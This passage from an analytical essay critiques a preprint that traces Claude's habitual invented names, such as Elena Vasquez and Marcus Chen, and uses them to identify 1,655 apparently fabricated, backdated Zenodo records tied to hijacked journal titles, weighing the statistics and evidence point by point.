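| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.07 |

If the names Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez were unrelated within each model's answers, about 10% of Opus 4's answers would be expected to contain both, but 20% did. For Sonnet 4.5, the expected figure was 2% and the actual figure was 10%, since all three answers with Marcus Chen also had Elena Vasquez. Across the nine versions, about 13 answers would be expected to contain both names, and 26 did. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

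Even so, the names could appear together without either one prompting the other, because the calculation wrongly treats all 30 prompts as interchangeable. Suppose half the prompts resemble text in which Claude uses its stock names, so that each of the two names has a 50% chance of appearing, independently of the other. The other half never produce either name. Each name then appears in 25% of all answers, so the expected rate for both is about 6%. But both would actually appear in a quarter of the answers to the first half of the prompts, or 12.5% of the total. That is twice the expected rate, which is roughly the ratio the nine Claude versions show.

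The real prompts differ in how many names they leave room for. One is for a list of the staff of a university neuroscience department, which allows many names, while others are for only two. The prompt for a male and female duo practically calls for one stock woman and one stock man. Marcus Chen may just be Claude's usual name for a man. Sonnet 4 never used the name when asked for one expert, but used it in 30% of its answers when asked for two. That would be expected if the model made its first scientist a woman and its second a man, whatever the woman's name was.

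The limited number of people in each answer has the opposite effect. If an answer names only two people and one is Elena Vasquez, only one place is left for Marcus Chen. This tends to make any two names less likely to appear together, so the simple calculation may overstate how often to expect that by chance.

Repeating one pair prompt several hundred times would largely settle whether the model connects the two names with each other or with a type of request, because the prompt would no longer vary. All nine Claude versions received the same prompts, so Brzozowski and Chung could also check their existing answers to see whether the pair keeps appearing in response to the same few. The reason for the link matters less for finding AI-written pages, since two ghost names on one page are a stronger sign than one either way.

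The evidence for the other groups of names is weaker. Gemini used Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova together in 37% of its pair answers, but the paper does not give their separate rates for those prompts, so we can't tell whether they appeared together more often than chance would predict. If Aris Thorne was as common there as in the single-person answers, Lena Petrova would need to appear in only 40% of the pair answers for chance to produce the 37%. Elara Voss had a different partner each time GPT used her in a pair. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a real difference between the companies' models. They may be right, but she was much rarer than Elena Vasquez, so a moderately frequent partner would have had few opportunities to appear.

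In six of its trio answers (20%), Claude Opus 4 combined Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen with a woman called either Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo, which Sonnet 4 never did. The researchers conclude that the Sonnet models settled on a "locked" pair and the Opus models on a trio. The result is some evidence of a difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but "locked" is too strong, because 11 of the 18 pair answers in which Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez did not include Marcus Chen.

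### Whether Anthropic suppressed the names

Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to the names being "actively suppressed at model release boundaries", meaning that Anthropic noticed them and trained them out of new versions. They conclude from this suppression that the names had been strong enough to attract notice. That argument is circular, because a falling rate shows that someone noticed the names only if the fall was deliberate.

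There are some reasons to think Anthropic made the change deliberately. Elena Vasquez dropped from 20 single-person answers in Sonnet 4 to two in Sonnet 4.5, and stayed there. Marcus Chen also became rarer in the pair answers. Users were complaining in public, so Anthropic could have heard about the problem. Brzozowski and Chung cite a 2025 post by Chad Kovac, who advised people writing with AI to ban "Chen, Marcus, and Sarah" in their prompts.

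Anthropic does try to correct other verbal habits. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the instructions that accompany every conversation in the Claude app for two recent models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the newer set, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". None of the changes Willison describes concerns invented names.

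Instructions of that kind could not have caused the decline, because Brzozowski and Chung used the API, and Anthropic says the app's instructions do not apply to it. The change must have been in the models themselves, most likely in their training.

The sequence of results does not fit a deliberate campaign to suppress the name very well. After dropping sharply in Sonnet 4.5, the name returned in the next three models, and Opus 4.5 used it as often as Opus 4 had. The paper attributes this to incomplete suppression in the Haiku and Opus models. That is possible, but incomplete suppression could explain almost any pattern of rises and falls. Within the Opus models, the name fell overall from nine answers to three, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in ten.

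Large differences between Claude models also occur without any suppression. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 have the same date in their version names, yet one used Elena Vasquez in 66% of its single-person answers and the other in 30%. That name had replaced Elena Rodriguez, which earlier Claude models used most. Brzozowski and Chung describe the change as a handover between generations and don't suggest that Anthropic arranged it. A new mixture of training text could make a name less common as easily as more common. Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse words appeared in under 4% of the stories in OLMo's later training data, so replacing a fairly small dataset might be enough to change how often a model uses a name.

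The counting method may partly explain the decline. The program counted only exact matches for "Elena Vasquez", but a model can keep the first name and vary the surname. When Voss asked Sonnet 4.5 for a protagonist, only five of the 100 names were Elena Vasquez, but 40 had the first name Elena, with surnames including Marchetti, Voss, Marsh and Moretti. Elena was still by far the model's most common first name for a protagonist, and it still named every software developer Marcus Chen. If Anthropic had tried to remove these names by September 2025, the results were very uneven.

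*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* examined what happens when models are forbidden to use their favourite names. The researchers gave each of 20 models a list of its own 20 most frequent names to avoid, then measured the probability that two characters picked at random from its stories would share a name. Collisions between the old favourites fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while collisions between new names rose to 1.4%. Overall, collisions fell by more than three-quarters. Google's Gemma 3 began to use Hemlock, which appeared 44 times. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters at all, but once it had a list of forbidden names it used Zorvath 78 times. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge elsewhere. They found the same pattern in a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid certain names.

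If Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid a short list of names, Sonnet 4.6 might favour a few new ones instead. If it had made Claude's writing more varied in general, the names would be spread more evenly. An ordinary change of training data could produce either result, so new favourites would not prove suppression, but an even spread would count against a simple ban. Brzozowski and Chung could check this because they extracted every name from the answers. However, their table covers only four names, which together account for two of Sonnet 4.6's 30 single-person answers, and the paper does not show what the model called the other experts. In the appendix, they write that Priya displaced Elena in later versions of Claude and refer to their main results, but those results do not include Priya.

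The decline is real, at least in the Sonnet models, but its cause is unknown. Evidence from Anthropic would help most to explain it, but Brzozowski and Chung cite no statement by the company about invented names, and Maiberg's article does not quote one.

### Tests on newer models

The later paper *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* shows that language models still overuse certain names, although it covers fiction and not invented experts. The researchers collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German between May and July 2026. When the models could choose names freely, a model's most common name made up more than a fifth of its characters on average. Popularity among real parents does not explain this. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of the babies in the French register.

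As in the earlier test, the favourite names depended on the model. Gemma 3 preferred Tiber in English, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preferred Elias in all four languages, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models preferred Elara. In one of the experiments, Gemini's dominant character was Elias Thorne, who has the same surname as Gemini 2.5 Flash's Aris Thorne. The name may have changed between versions again, this time in the first name, though the two tests used different kinds of prompt and different sizes of model.

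The study also helps answer whether reasoning leads a model to choose more varied names and whether the most common names differ between languages. Brzozowski and Chung left both questions open because they switched off Gemini's reasoning step and tested only in English. In the four model families where the comparison was possible, reasoning did not reduce the repetition and may have slightly increased it. The most common names in different languages overlapped little, so a search for Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen would probably miss much of the machine-written text in French or German.

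It did not include any Claude models or test whether particular names appear together. Hamilton and Mimno included Claude Haiku 4.5 and found a character named Marcus in 1,822 of their 20,000 stories, but they counted first names and pooled that figure across four companies' models. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the Fable 5.1 that Willison examined, but no published test appears to have tried the pair prompts on them. The evidence that Claude uses particular names together still comes from 30 prompts that Brzozowski and Chung sent once to each of nine versions of Claude.

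## How the 1,655 records on Zenodo were found and judged false

Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and counted the authors afterwards. The records are therefore a partial test of the name experiments, because a journal search returns whoever is supposed to have published in it, while a search for Elena Vasquez would have returned only her papers.

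The test is only partial because Brzozowski and Chung had seen the two titles in their "ghost-author corpus", the papers they had already collected by searching for ghost names. Anyone who looks up a journal because a ghost name has appeared in it should expect to find at least one there. That doesn't explain why Elena Vasquez appears 77 times, so her high count is still informative.

### The search and the six exceptions

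Zenodo allows programs to search its published records. According to *REST API*, a program receives at most 25 results per request without an account and 100 with one, so collecting the 1,661 records that matched the two titles would have taken between 17 and 67 requests. A search can include or exclude older versions of a record. The preprint's appendix lists the Google queries for ResearchGate but not the query for Zenodo, so it is unclear whether the total includes several versions of some papers, or how closely a journal's title had to match.

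The match seems to have been fairly loose, because six of the results came from a real journal with a similar name. Their authors had deposited these six papers themselves, and each record linked to the DOI issued by the journal's publisher. Brzozowski and Chung set the six aside as genuine. The other 1,655 had DOIs beginning with 10.5281/zenodo, which Zenodo issues itself, and Brzozowski and Chung classed all of them as ghost-authored.

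Brzozowski and Chung call this prefix a "lossless filter", meaning that it separated the false records from the genuine ones without mistakes. Testing that claim requires comparing the filter's results with another way of telling which records are false, and they report no such comparison. They used the prefix both to sort the records and to decide which were false, so no result could have shown the filter to be wrong.

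The prefix shows only that Zenodo issued the DOI. According to Crossref (2025), hundreds of organisations and tens of thousands of individual users share it. Some are genuine journals. *Odonatologica* used Zenodo DOIs up to the first half of volume 49 and then switched to Crossref. The Latin-American Journal of Computing, which the Escuela Politécnica Nacional in Ecuador publishes, sends each paper to at least two reviewers and gets every article's DOI through Zenodo. A blogger complained in iPhylo's *On having multiple DOI registration* (2015) that new articles in the zoology journal *Revue Suisse de Zoologie* were receiving Zenodo DOIs and would therefore be missing from Crossref.

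An individual author can also get a Zenodo DOI for a genuine article by mistake. The upload form asks whether the work already has a DOI, and an author who forgets about the publisher's DOI and answers "no" receives a new one. If a seventh author from the similarly named journal had done this, Brzozowski and Chung's rule would have included a real person's genuine paper in the 1,655.

There is no reason to think that many such mistakes occurred, but a small manual check would have put an upper limit on their number. If 3% of the records, or about 50, were by real authors, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them only about one time in twenty, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. If Brzozowski and Chung had investigated the authorship of 100 randomly chosen records and found no real person, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 50 of the 1,655 were misjudged.

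### The missing journals

Brzozowski and Chung support their verdict with three markers that they say all 1,655 records share: a journal that does not seem to exist, a false publication date, and no link to a publisher's DOI. They call these markers "independently verifiable", which is fair, since anyone can look them up. But the markers overlap a good deal in practice, so they are not independent of one another.

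The evidence against the journals is that neither title has an exact match in Crossref, and that Brzozowski and Chung found no publisher and no ISSN, the serial number that identifies a journal. The Crossref result is weak evidence when the records have Zenodo DOIs, because Crossref says that a search of its system for a Zenodo DOI finds nothing. It also tells journals that already use Zenodo that they can leave their old articles there if they don't need them to appear in Crossref. A genuine small journal that relied entirely on Zenodo could therefore have no match in Crossref.

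The lack of a publisher and an ISSN is more serious. The *Latin-American Journal of Computing* is backed by a university and has a street address and separate ISSNs for its print and electronic editions. Two websites publish PDFs under the titles in the Zenodo records, but Brzozowski and Chung consider both sites fake.

The records also give volume and issue numbers, which Brzozowski and Chung describe as internally consistent. A genuine journal's numbers would be consistent too, so this isn't evidence that the records are false. It suggests that the depositor used a list or a program rather than making up each record's details separately.

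### The gap between the dates

Brzozowski and Chung call the gap between the typed dates and the DOI registrations in spring 2026 "proof of deliberate backdating". The registration dates are reliable because the depositor cannot change them. The old dates were also deliberate, since a person or a program must have replaced the form's default date more than 1,600 times.

Backdating, however, means giving a false date. Under the rule in *Create new upload*, an old date is correct for a paper that came out years ago. *Uploading and tagging publication on Zenodo*, a guide from the European research project RI-VIS, gives the same instruction. Maiberg missed this distinction when he explained backdating as a difference between the publication date and the upload date, a definition that would include every older paper an author properly archives.

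Old papers with new DOIs are common on Zenodo. One of its largest collections, the Biodiversity Literature Repository, holds articles about plant and animal species along with their illustrations. Plazi, which co-founded the collection, converts journals' back issues into digital documents, according to Plazi's *Biodiversity Literature Repository*. OpenAIRE's *The Biodiversity Literature Repository passes the 200 000 items milestone* reported that the collection made up more than 60% of all Zenodo deposits when it reached 200,000 items.

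If the two journals never existed, the dates in the 1,655 records are almost certainly false, unless the two websites posted the same PDFs at the time. Under Zenodo's guidance, the date should be when the work became public, regardless of the quality of the venue, so 2021 would be correct for a PDF that the websites posted that year. This is a realistic possibility because Brzozowski and Chung believe that the Zenodo records reuse the websites' journal details and author names. They do not say whether they found any of the 1,655 papers on the websites, or when the websites first posted them. Archived copies of the sites from those years could show whether the papers were there.

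Elena Vasquez's name is some separate evidence that the dates are false. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, and the oldest versions that Brzozowski and Chung found habitually using her name came out in May 2025. If Claude invented the author of a paper, nobody could have published that paper under her name in 2020, 2021 or 2022. This argument applies to at most 77 records and assumes that Claude supplied the name. The preprint doesn't give those records' publication dates, so some could be dated late enough in 2023 for Claude to have supplied it.

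### The missing link to a publisher

All 1,655 records have an empty "related identifiers" field, where a depositor can link to the publisher's version of a paper. Brzozowski and Chung write that legitimate self-archived papers "invariably" contain such a link. But they describe only six legitimate papers from this search, the ones they set aside, and that is too few to support "invariably". Even if four in ten legitimate papers lacked the link, all six would have it about one time in twenty.

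Those six papers were not a random sample either. Their authors had all entered the publisher's DOI, and people who do that are probably also more likely to fill in an optional field. A large group of genuine journal articles with Zenodo DOIs, such as those in the *Latin-American Journal of Computing*, would be a better comparison. Many of them may also have an empty field, since an article whose only DOI comes from Zenodo has no publisher's DOI to link to.

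A journal that doesn't exist has no DOIs of its own, so a record that names one will have a Zenodo DOI and an empty field where the link to a publisher would go. Once a reader accepts that the journals are fictitious, the empty field adds very little evidence.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose that, out of 1,000 genuine articles on Zenodo, 100 are from journals outside Crossref, 300 are several years older than their DOIs, and 200 have no link to a publisher. If these features were unrelated, only about six articles would be expected to have all of them:

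$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 6$$

But suppose all 100 articles from journals outside Crossref also lack the link, because they have no publisher's DOI, and half of them come from back issues. Then 50 genuine articles would have all of these features, about eight times as many.

| Feature of the records | What it establishes | Genuine deposits that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal title not in Crossref | Nobody registered a journal there under exactly that title | Articles from a journal that relies on Zenodo for its DOIs |
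| No ISSN or publisher found | The journal has no traceable organisation behind it | Perhaps articles from a very small or informal journal |
| Publication date years before the DOI | Somebody entered an old date in 2026 | Back issues and older papers that authors archive |
| No link to a publisher's DOI | The depositor left an optional field empty | Papers that never had a publisher's DOI |

The records' claims of earlier publication in a scholarly journal are very probably false in nearly every case, although each marker alone is weaker evidence than the preprint suggests. The best innocent explanation is that a small journal uploaded its archive, which would explain the missing Crossref entry, the old dates and the empty field. It would not explain the missing ISSN and publisher, and it is implausible at this scale. The two journals would have had to publish about 400 papers a year between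 them from 2020 to 2023, yet Brzozowski and Chung could not find out who ran them.

### The uploads in March and April 2026

Brzozowski and Chung also counted the uploads by month. Through 2025, only one or two records a month named either journal. Then 991 appeared in March 2026 and 666 in April.

These figures do not quite agree with the others in the preprint. The two months add up to 1,657 records, two more than the reported total, and the uploads from 2025 add at least another 12. If 99% of the 1,655 records date from March and April, those months should account for only about 1,638. Including the six genuine papers raises the total to 1,661, which is still too low to cover both the two months and the earlier uploads. The monthly chart may come from a slightly different download. The discrepancy is only one or two per cent, far too small to cast doubt on the sudden increase.

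The preprint calls the increase "unambiguous evidence of automation" and describes it as roughly 25 records a day for sixty consecutive days. The monthly totals give an average of 27 a day over 61 days, with 32 a day in March and 22 in April. They don't establish that records were uploaded every day, because uploading several hundred records on each of only a few days would produce the same totals.

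One person could have uploaded an average of 27 records a day by hand. If filling in the form takes five minutes, the work would take a little over two hours a day, or about 138 hours in total. A program sending one request per second could have uploaded the whole collection in less than two hours, since each record takes four requests. The uploads may have been spread over two months because the papers were still being written, because Zenodo limits how quickly programs can send requests, or because the depositor wanted to avoid attention.

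A program probably uploaded the records, since typing in 1,655 sets of journal details by hand would be tedious and Zenodo explains how to avoid it. The exact times at which DataCite registered the DOIs could settle the matter, and they are in records that Brzozowski and Chung had already consulted. DOIs registered every few seconds, or steadily throughout the night, would be much better evidence of a program than a monthly total. Zenodo also stores the account number of each deposit's owner. The preprint does not include a count of these accounts, so it is unclear whether the records came from one depositor or many.

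Even clear proof of automation would not show that the records are false. Plazi's *Why do we need BLR to store scholarly taxonomic articles?* notes that contributors can upload to Zenodo in batches, and OpenAIRE lists "machine upload" among the repository's advantages. The increase is better evidence that the records have a common origin. If more than 1,600 papers from the same two obscure journals arrived within two months, after almost none the year before, they probably came from one person or group, which would make evidence about some of the papers relevant to the others.

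### The names in the author lists

| Listed author | Records | Share of the 1,655 |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Vasquez | 77 | 4.7% |
| Liam Chen | 74 | 4.5% |
| Sofia Jensen | 48 | 2.9% |
| Sofia Rodriguez | 40 | 2.4% |
| Julian Styles | 39 | 2.4% |
| Eight Italian-sounding names | 17 each | 1.0% each |

Brzozowski and Chung emphasise that Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author in a collection they gathered without searching for her. Her lead means little, because she has only three more records than Liam Chen. If the two names were equally likely to appear, chance would produce a gap of at least three almost nine times out of ten. Liam Chen is not a known ghost name, so a name can be about as common in these records without being one.

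Elena Vasquez appears 77 times in the records. A real Elena Vasquez would have had to publish about 19 papers a year in two journals that nobody can trace. A much simpler explanation is that Claude tends to produce her name, and this tendency is the best evidence that a language model supplied at least some of the author names.

Marcus Chen, her supposed partner, is not among the thirteen most frequent authors, so he can appear on no more than 17 records. When Claude Sonnet 4 invented pairs of experts, he was in seven of the 18 answers that included Elena Vasquez. At that rate, about 30 of her 77 Zenodo records should list him too. The depositor may have used a different model, or a prompt that produced different co-authors. The most frequent names on Zenodo are evidence for Elena Vasquez as a ghost name, but not for the couple in the preprint's title.

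The eight Italian-sounding names are unusual in a different way, because each appears the same number of times. If each had appeared independently about 17 times on average, all eight totals would match less than once in ten million attempts. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that the depositor used a second prompt or rotated through a separate list of authors. Rotating through a list would give each name the same number of papers.

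Equal totals would also result if the eight always appeared together on the same 17 papers, as the members of a real research group might. In that case, the tie wouldn't be evidence of whether they exist. If the names appeared in many different combinations and still had equal totals, a program would almost certainly be responsible. The preprint doesn't specify whether the eight share records, but this would be easy to check.

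At least 1,241 records, or 75% of the collection, list none of the thirteen names in the table, and the number is higher if any of those names appear together on a record. The preprint gives no author names for those records, so its readers cannot check whether the people credited on them exist.

### From a false record to a fictitious author

A record can be false in several ways, and the markers are evidence only about its journal, date and DOI, not its author. A real researcher could have paid a fake journal to publish an article, perhaps without realising the journal was fake, and the journal's operator could later have uploaded the article to Zenodo. That record would have every marker even though its author was real. A record that impersonated a real scientist could also have the same markers.

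Brzozowski and Chung needed to investigate the credited authors themselves to rule out such cases. They write in their introduction that they searched for the person "in every case we document", but they describe a manual review only for the ResearchGate records, not for those from Zenodo. They also do not say whether the Zenodo records give the authors' institutions, an optional field. Without an institution, a search for a name as common in Italy as Alessandro Bianchi would be almost useless, because some real researcher is bound to have it.

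*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026), a study of accounts that used fake papers to collect citations, calls co-authors "non-existent" if nobody could confirm their names and institutions from public information. Under that definition, some of them may be real people with little public information online. Brzozowski and Chung do not report even that much checking for the Zenodo records, so "ghost-authored" is an inference from the rest of the record.

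The ResearchGate study found another reason why a recent upload might have an old date. Papers from before about 2022 had many more authors and seemed legitimate, and the researchers suspected that the fake accounts had uploaded them again to claim a share of the credit. Some of the Zenodo papers could also be older work by real people, copied and relabelled. Comparing the titles and text with published articles would detect this. The preprint reports neither this comparison nor any test of whether a language model wrote the papers, so the evidence that they are AI-generated comes mainly from the names.

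Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, had stronger evidence that a publication was fake because she could compare it directly with her own work. According to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, she opened a publication that had cited her and found what seemed to be a rewritten version of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The six listed authors did not exist, although three were listed at the same institutions as O'Brien and her colleagues. A real university next to an author's name therefore does not prove that the author is real, because anyone can copy an institution from a genuine paper.

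Brzozowski and Chung concede that some ghost names may belong to real researchers, but among the thirteen most frequent authors this applies only to Elena Vasquez. For the others, including Liam Chen and Julian Styles, the only risk is that ordinary people have the same names.

There is still a good case for their conclusion, and it depends more on the records' common origin than on any of the markers. Almost all the records arrived within two months, under the same two titles and with the same range of false dates. Whoever deposited them apparently invented a publication history for each paper, and the most common author has a name that Claude habitually invents. A depositor who had made up everything else would have had little reason to look for real people to name as authors, unless those people were customers. Customers are also unlikely to explain the most frequent authors, because few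 real researchers would want 77 papers in untraceable journals, and eight separate customers would probably not all order exactly 17.

This argument is strongest for the 77 records that list Elena Vasquez. It applies fairly well to her co-authors on those papers, since a real scientist would have little reason to publish with an invented colleague. It is weaker for the 1,241 or more records without any of the thirteen names, because a depositor could have mixed paying customers with invented authors and left the same markers. It hardly applies to the few records that appeared before March 2026. These were deposited one or two a month, as genuine records might be, and Brzozowski and Chung counted them as ghost-authored because the records named one of the two journals and had a Zenodo DOI.

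## The two journal titles and the likely purposes of the records

One of the two titles belongs to a real journal, although Brzozowski and Chung treat both journals as inventions. *Journal of Functional Materials* is the English title of *Gongneng Cailiao*, a Chinese journal with the ISSN 1001-9731. Brzozowski and Chung found that number on one of the two websites that publish PDFs under the titles in the Zenodo records. Whoever runs that site appears to have used the real journal's identity, a fraud known as journal hijacking. Hijackers usually want fees from authors, and invented authors pay none, so hijacking alone doesn't explain the records.

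### How journal hijacking works

A hijacker copies the title and ISSN of a genuine journal, claims to publish it, and charges researchers to publish articles that no reviewer reads. Abalkina describes two methods in *Journal hijacking*. Hijackers can build a second website for an existing journal and present it as the official one, or register a web address that the real publisher has given up. After the *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing, someone took over its web address and accepted hundreds of papers from different disciplines. Web of Science, one of the two main commercial citation databases, then indexed them.

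Anna Abalkina, a research fellow at Freie Universität Berlin who studies academic fraud, writes that hijackers look for small, specialised journals, especially those that appear only in print or in a local language, because the false site may be the only one authors can find. The method has worked particularly well with Chinese journals. In Retraction Watch's *In the name of Scopus, one hijacked journal easily tricks authors*, a former colleague of a senior researcher describes how the researcher unknowingly published in a clone of the *Journal of China University of Mining and Technology*.

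The best targets are journals in Web of Science or Scopus, since many universities give their staff credit for publishing in journals that these databases cover. Abalkina identified 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus since 2013. Scopus had indexed unauthorised papers from 33 of them, had a compromised homepage link for 23, and had both problems for the other 11.

The income can be large. A clone of the *Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology* published more than 5,000 articles in 2021 and charged $200 for each, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. If every author paid, it earned over $1 million that year. In an interview with Retraction Watch (2025), Abalkina estimated that some hijacked journals with papers in Scopus could earn that much within several months. Other false journals charge as little as $25, probably because many of their authors work in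 countries where researchers can't afford more.

An established journal should have years of back issues, but a new clone has none. Abalkina reports that hijackers may fill the gap with a false archive of articles that they copy from other hijacked journals or generate with AI. Some put the older articles behind a paywall, probably because the articles have no text.

Abalkina found more than 60 websites of hijacked journals by analysing their archives, according to Retraction Watch. The same papers appear under several journal titles, often on sites with identical layouts. Brzozowski and Chung do not report comparing the Zenodo papers with the archives of other hijacked journals.

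### Which journals the titles belong to

Several independent listings connect the title *Journal of Functional Materials* with the Chinese journal. Researcher.Life's *Gongneng Cailiao/Journal of Functional Materials*, a directory entry for prospective authors, gives the Chinese and English titles and names the Chongqing Instrument Materials Research Institute as the publisher. Oriprobe's *Journal of Functional Materials*, a table of contents from 2016, gives only the English title, with the same ISSN, and includes an article from Nanjing Tech University on removing toluene and benzene from waste gas. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University faculty page also uses the English title and this ISSN for 2016 papers.

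Brzozowski and Chung nearly noticed this. They identify the ISSN as that of *Gongneng Cailiao*, a legitimate journal that Scopus has indexed since 1993, but they translate its title as *Functional Materials*, without "Journal of". In the same section they write that neither title in the Zenodo records has an ISSN or a publisher. They may mean that the false website has no ISSN of its own, which could well be true, but the claim is wrong about the title itself. The lack of an exact match in Crossref doesn't support the claim, because a Chinese journal can register its DOIs with another agency or list itself under its Chinese name.

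A reader can therefore no longer dismiss the records that name the *Journal of Functional Materials* on the ground that the journal doesn't exist. But the records are easier to test, because a real journal has tables of contents. If a record puts a paper in a particular issue from 2021, anyone with access to the contents of that issue can check whether the paper is there. Brzozowski and Chung do not report doing this. If the volume numbers on Zenodo follow the Chinese journal's numbering, somebody copied its details with some care. Otherwise, somebody made up a sequence.

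Most of the papers are almost certainly missing from the real journal. The authors in the 2016 listing work at Chinese universities, and it would be very odd if the same journal had since published long runs of papers by Elena Vasquez, Julian Styles and Giulia Esposito. But a few records, most plausibly from before March 2026, may be genuine *Gongneng Cailiao* papers that their authors archived under the English title with a new Zenodo DOI. The preprint does not give the number of records for each title, so it is unclear how many of the 1,655 records the mistake affects.

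The *Journal of Computer Engineering* is harder to identify. Brzozowski and Chung give only the materials site's ISSN, though they write that both websites display real ones. The DOIs on the computer-engineering site begin with 10.9790/0661, as do those printed on articles in the *IOSR Journal of Computer Engineering* (electronic ISSN 2278-0661). The site's operator may have copied the pattern from that journal and dropped "IOSR" from the title. Anyone can copy a number from a published article, so the resemblance is no evidence that IOSR, the publisher, was involved with the site or the Zenodo records.

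According to Brzozowski and Chung, no agency has registered the DOIs on either site, and the codes do not link to anything. This may be true of every code they tried, but the preprint gives only the opening characters of the codes. A code that begins with 10.9790 but does not work can be a forgery that uses a real organisation's prefix, the part of a DOI before the slash. A list of complete codes from the site would let readers check whether any of them belong to IOSR articles.

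The site could also be imitating a Chinese journal. Abalkina and Retraction Watch maintain a public spreadsheet of false sites, the Hijacked Journal Checker, which Retraction Watch (2022) last updated on 6 April 2026. It lists a *Computer Engineering Journal* with the ISSN 1000-3428, but at a different address from this site. The next few entries include two clones of the Chinese journal *Computer Integrated Manufacturing Systems* and one of *Computer Research and Development*, so hijackers are plainly interested in Chinese computing journals. They also copy the same journal repeatedly. The trade publication *Seybold Journal*, for example, has had five false websites.

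Brzozowski and Chung do not mention the Checker. An entry for either of their two sites would be useful evidence, because Retraction Watch reviews each suspected case before adding it. A missing entry would mean much less. The list grew from just over 100 entries in May 2022 to more than 400 in December 2025, so many false journals have probably not been reported yet.

The materials journal almost exactly fits Abalkina's description of a typical target because it is Chinese, specialised and indexed in Scopus. The evidence that a journal's identity was borrowed is therefore strong for one title and only suggestive for the other.

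### The link between the websites and Zenodo

Brzozowski and Chung call the Zenodo uploads a "direct upgrade" of the two websites. They say the uploads use the same journal details and the same pool of ghost authors, but replace the dead DOIs with working ones. They conclude that someone noticed how little a fake journal's website resembles a credible academic record and used Zenodo to fix this.

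This makes some sense, because a Zenodo DOI works when clicked and is easier to get than the alternatives. Many hijackers print DOIs that start with 12, 16 or 20, although every real one starts with 10. The codes on these two sites do start with 10, so they look right until someone clicks on them. Abalkina writes that some fraudulent publishers register their own DOI prefix, but that requires joining an agency, which can expel them, while Zenodo requires only an account. Crossref, one such agency, suspended Springer Global Publications after a Retraction Watch report. Abalkina says the company had cloned the websites of journals from Springer, Elsevier and other major publishers.

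A working DOI would still be an odd credential for the journal, because it leads to a page on CERN's repository, while a real publisher would normally send readers to its own copy. Someone who follows the link and looks carefully would have more reason to be suspicious. The DOI would help the journal more if the intended audience is software, or a person who checks only that the DOI works.

The weaker part of the claim is that the websites and the records have a common operator. Brzozowski and Chung's word "upgrade" suggests this, though they don't quite assert it. The shared titles are good evidence of some connection, particularly because the researchers had already seen both titles on papers by ghost authors. The shared pool of authors would be better evidence, but the preprint contains no author names or counts from the websites. Readers can't tell whether the two collections share 50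 unusual names or just Elena Vasquez, a name any Claude user might have produced independently.

Someone unconnected with the sites could have copied their papers or used their journal titles. The depositor could also have got the titles from a language model, since they are generic enough for a model to have generated them for a fictional journal. That is less likely if the depositor used only these two, because a model generating a new journal title for each paper would probably have produced dozens. But Brzozowski and Chung searched for only two titles, so they could not have seen any others. Checking everything else that the same accounts uploaded would show whether the depositor used other titles and whether the 1,655 records are the whole collection.

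The files might be the quickest way to link the Zenodo records to the websites. A PDF from one of the websites would probably have the site's layout, its borrowed ISSN or one of its dead DOIs on the first page. If the same marks are on the Zenodo files, the depositor took them from the site or had access to the same templates. Brzozowski and Chung do not describe the files in enough detail to tell. The registration dates of the two web addresses would also help. If someone registered them in 2025, the sites themselves could not have published anything in 2020.

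### Possible reasons for the uploads

Nobody has publicly identified the depositor or shown what the records were for, and there may have been several depositors with different aims. Still, the records' features make some purposes more likely than others.

The records best fit a back catalogue for a false journal. That would explain their old dates, their consistent volume and issue numbers, and why they name so few journals. If the two titles shared the papers equally and both were monthly, each issue from 2020 to 2023 would have about 17 papers, which is a believable number. Invented authors would also suit this purpose, because the papers only have to fill space and nobody needs to pay for them or agree to them.

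Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist in Athens, investigated a journal with a similar problem after finding an article there under his name that he had not written. In *False authorship* (2025), he examined the 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations, and at least 48 appeared to be AI-generated. He chose those articles because they were the most likely to be fake, so the proportion across the whole journal may be lower. Some carried the names of researchers at prestigious institutions. Spinellis concluded that the journal appeared to use such papers to improve its standing and to attract authors who wanted more publications.

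That journal used real people's names, and Times Higher Education has reported on other false journals that took the names of famous researchers. A famous researcher's name gives a journal prestige that a name like Elena Vasquez doesn't, but the researcher may find out and complain. Whoever deposited the Zenodo papers seems either to have preferred names whose use nobody would complain about, or to have kept whatever names the model supplied without thinking about them.

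One difficulty with the back-catalogue explanation is that the two websites, as Brzozowski and Chung describe them, still used their own dead DOIs. If the operators had obtained more than 1,600 working ones, they would presumably want visitors to see them. They might not have finished updating the websites by May 2026, when the researchers last checked the records. Links from the websites to Zenodo would be the clearest confirmation of the back-catalogue explanation, and anyone can look for them.

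Selling authorship is a less likely purpose, though it could be lucrative. Paper mills, businesses that produce academic papers for sale, charge researchers to be listed as authors. One paid place on each of the 1,655 papers would bring in about $41,000 at $25 a place, or $331,000 at $200. But the most frequent names on Zenodo do not appear to belong to customers, and a customer who needs a publication in Scopus gets little from a repository that accepts almost anything. In cloned journals, by contrast, the buyers are real people with careers to advance. *Pesquisa FAPESP* reports that authors from India, Iraq and Uzbekistan were especially prominent in the false Romanian journal.

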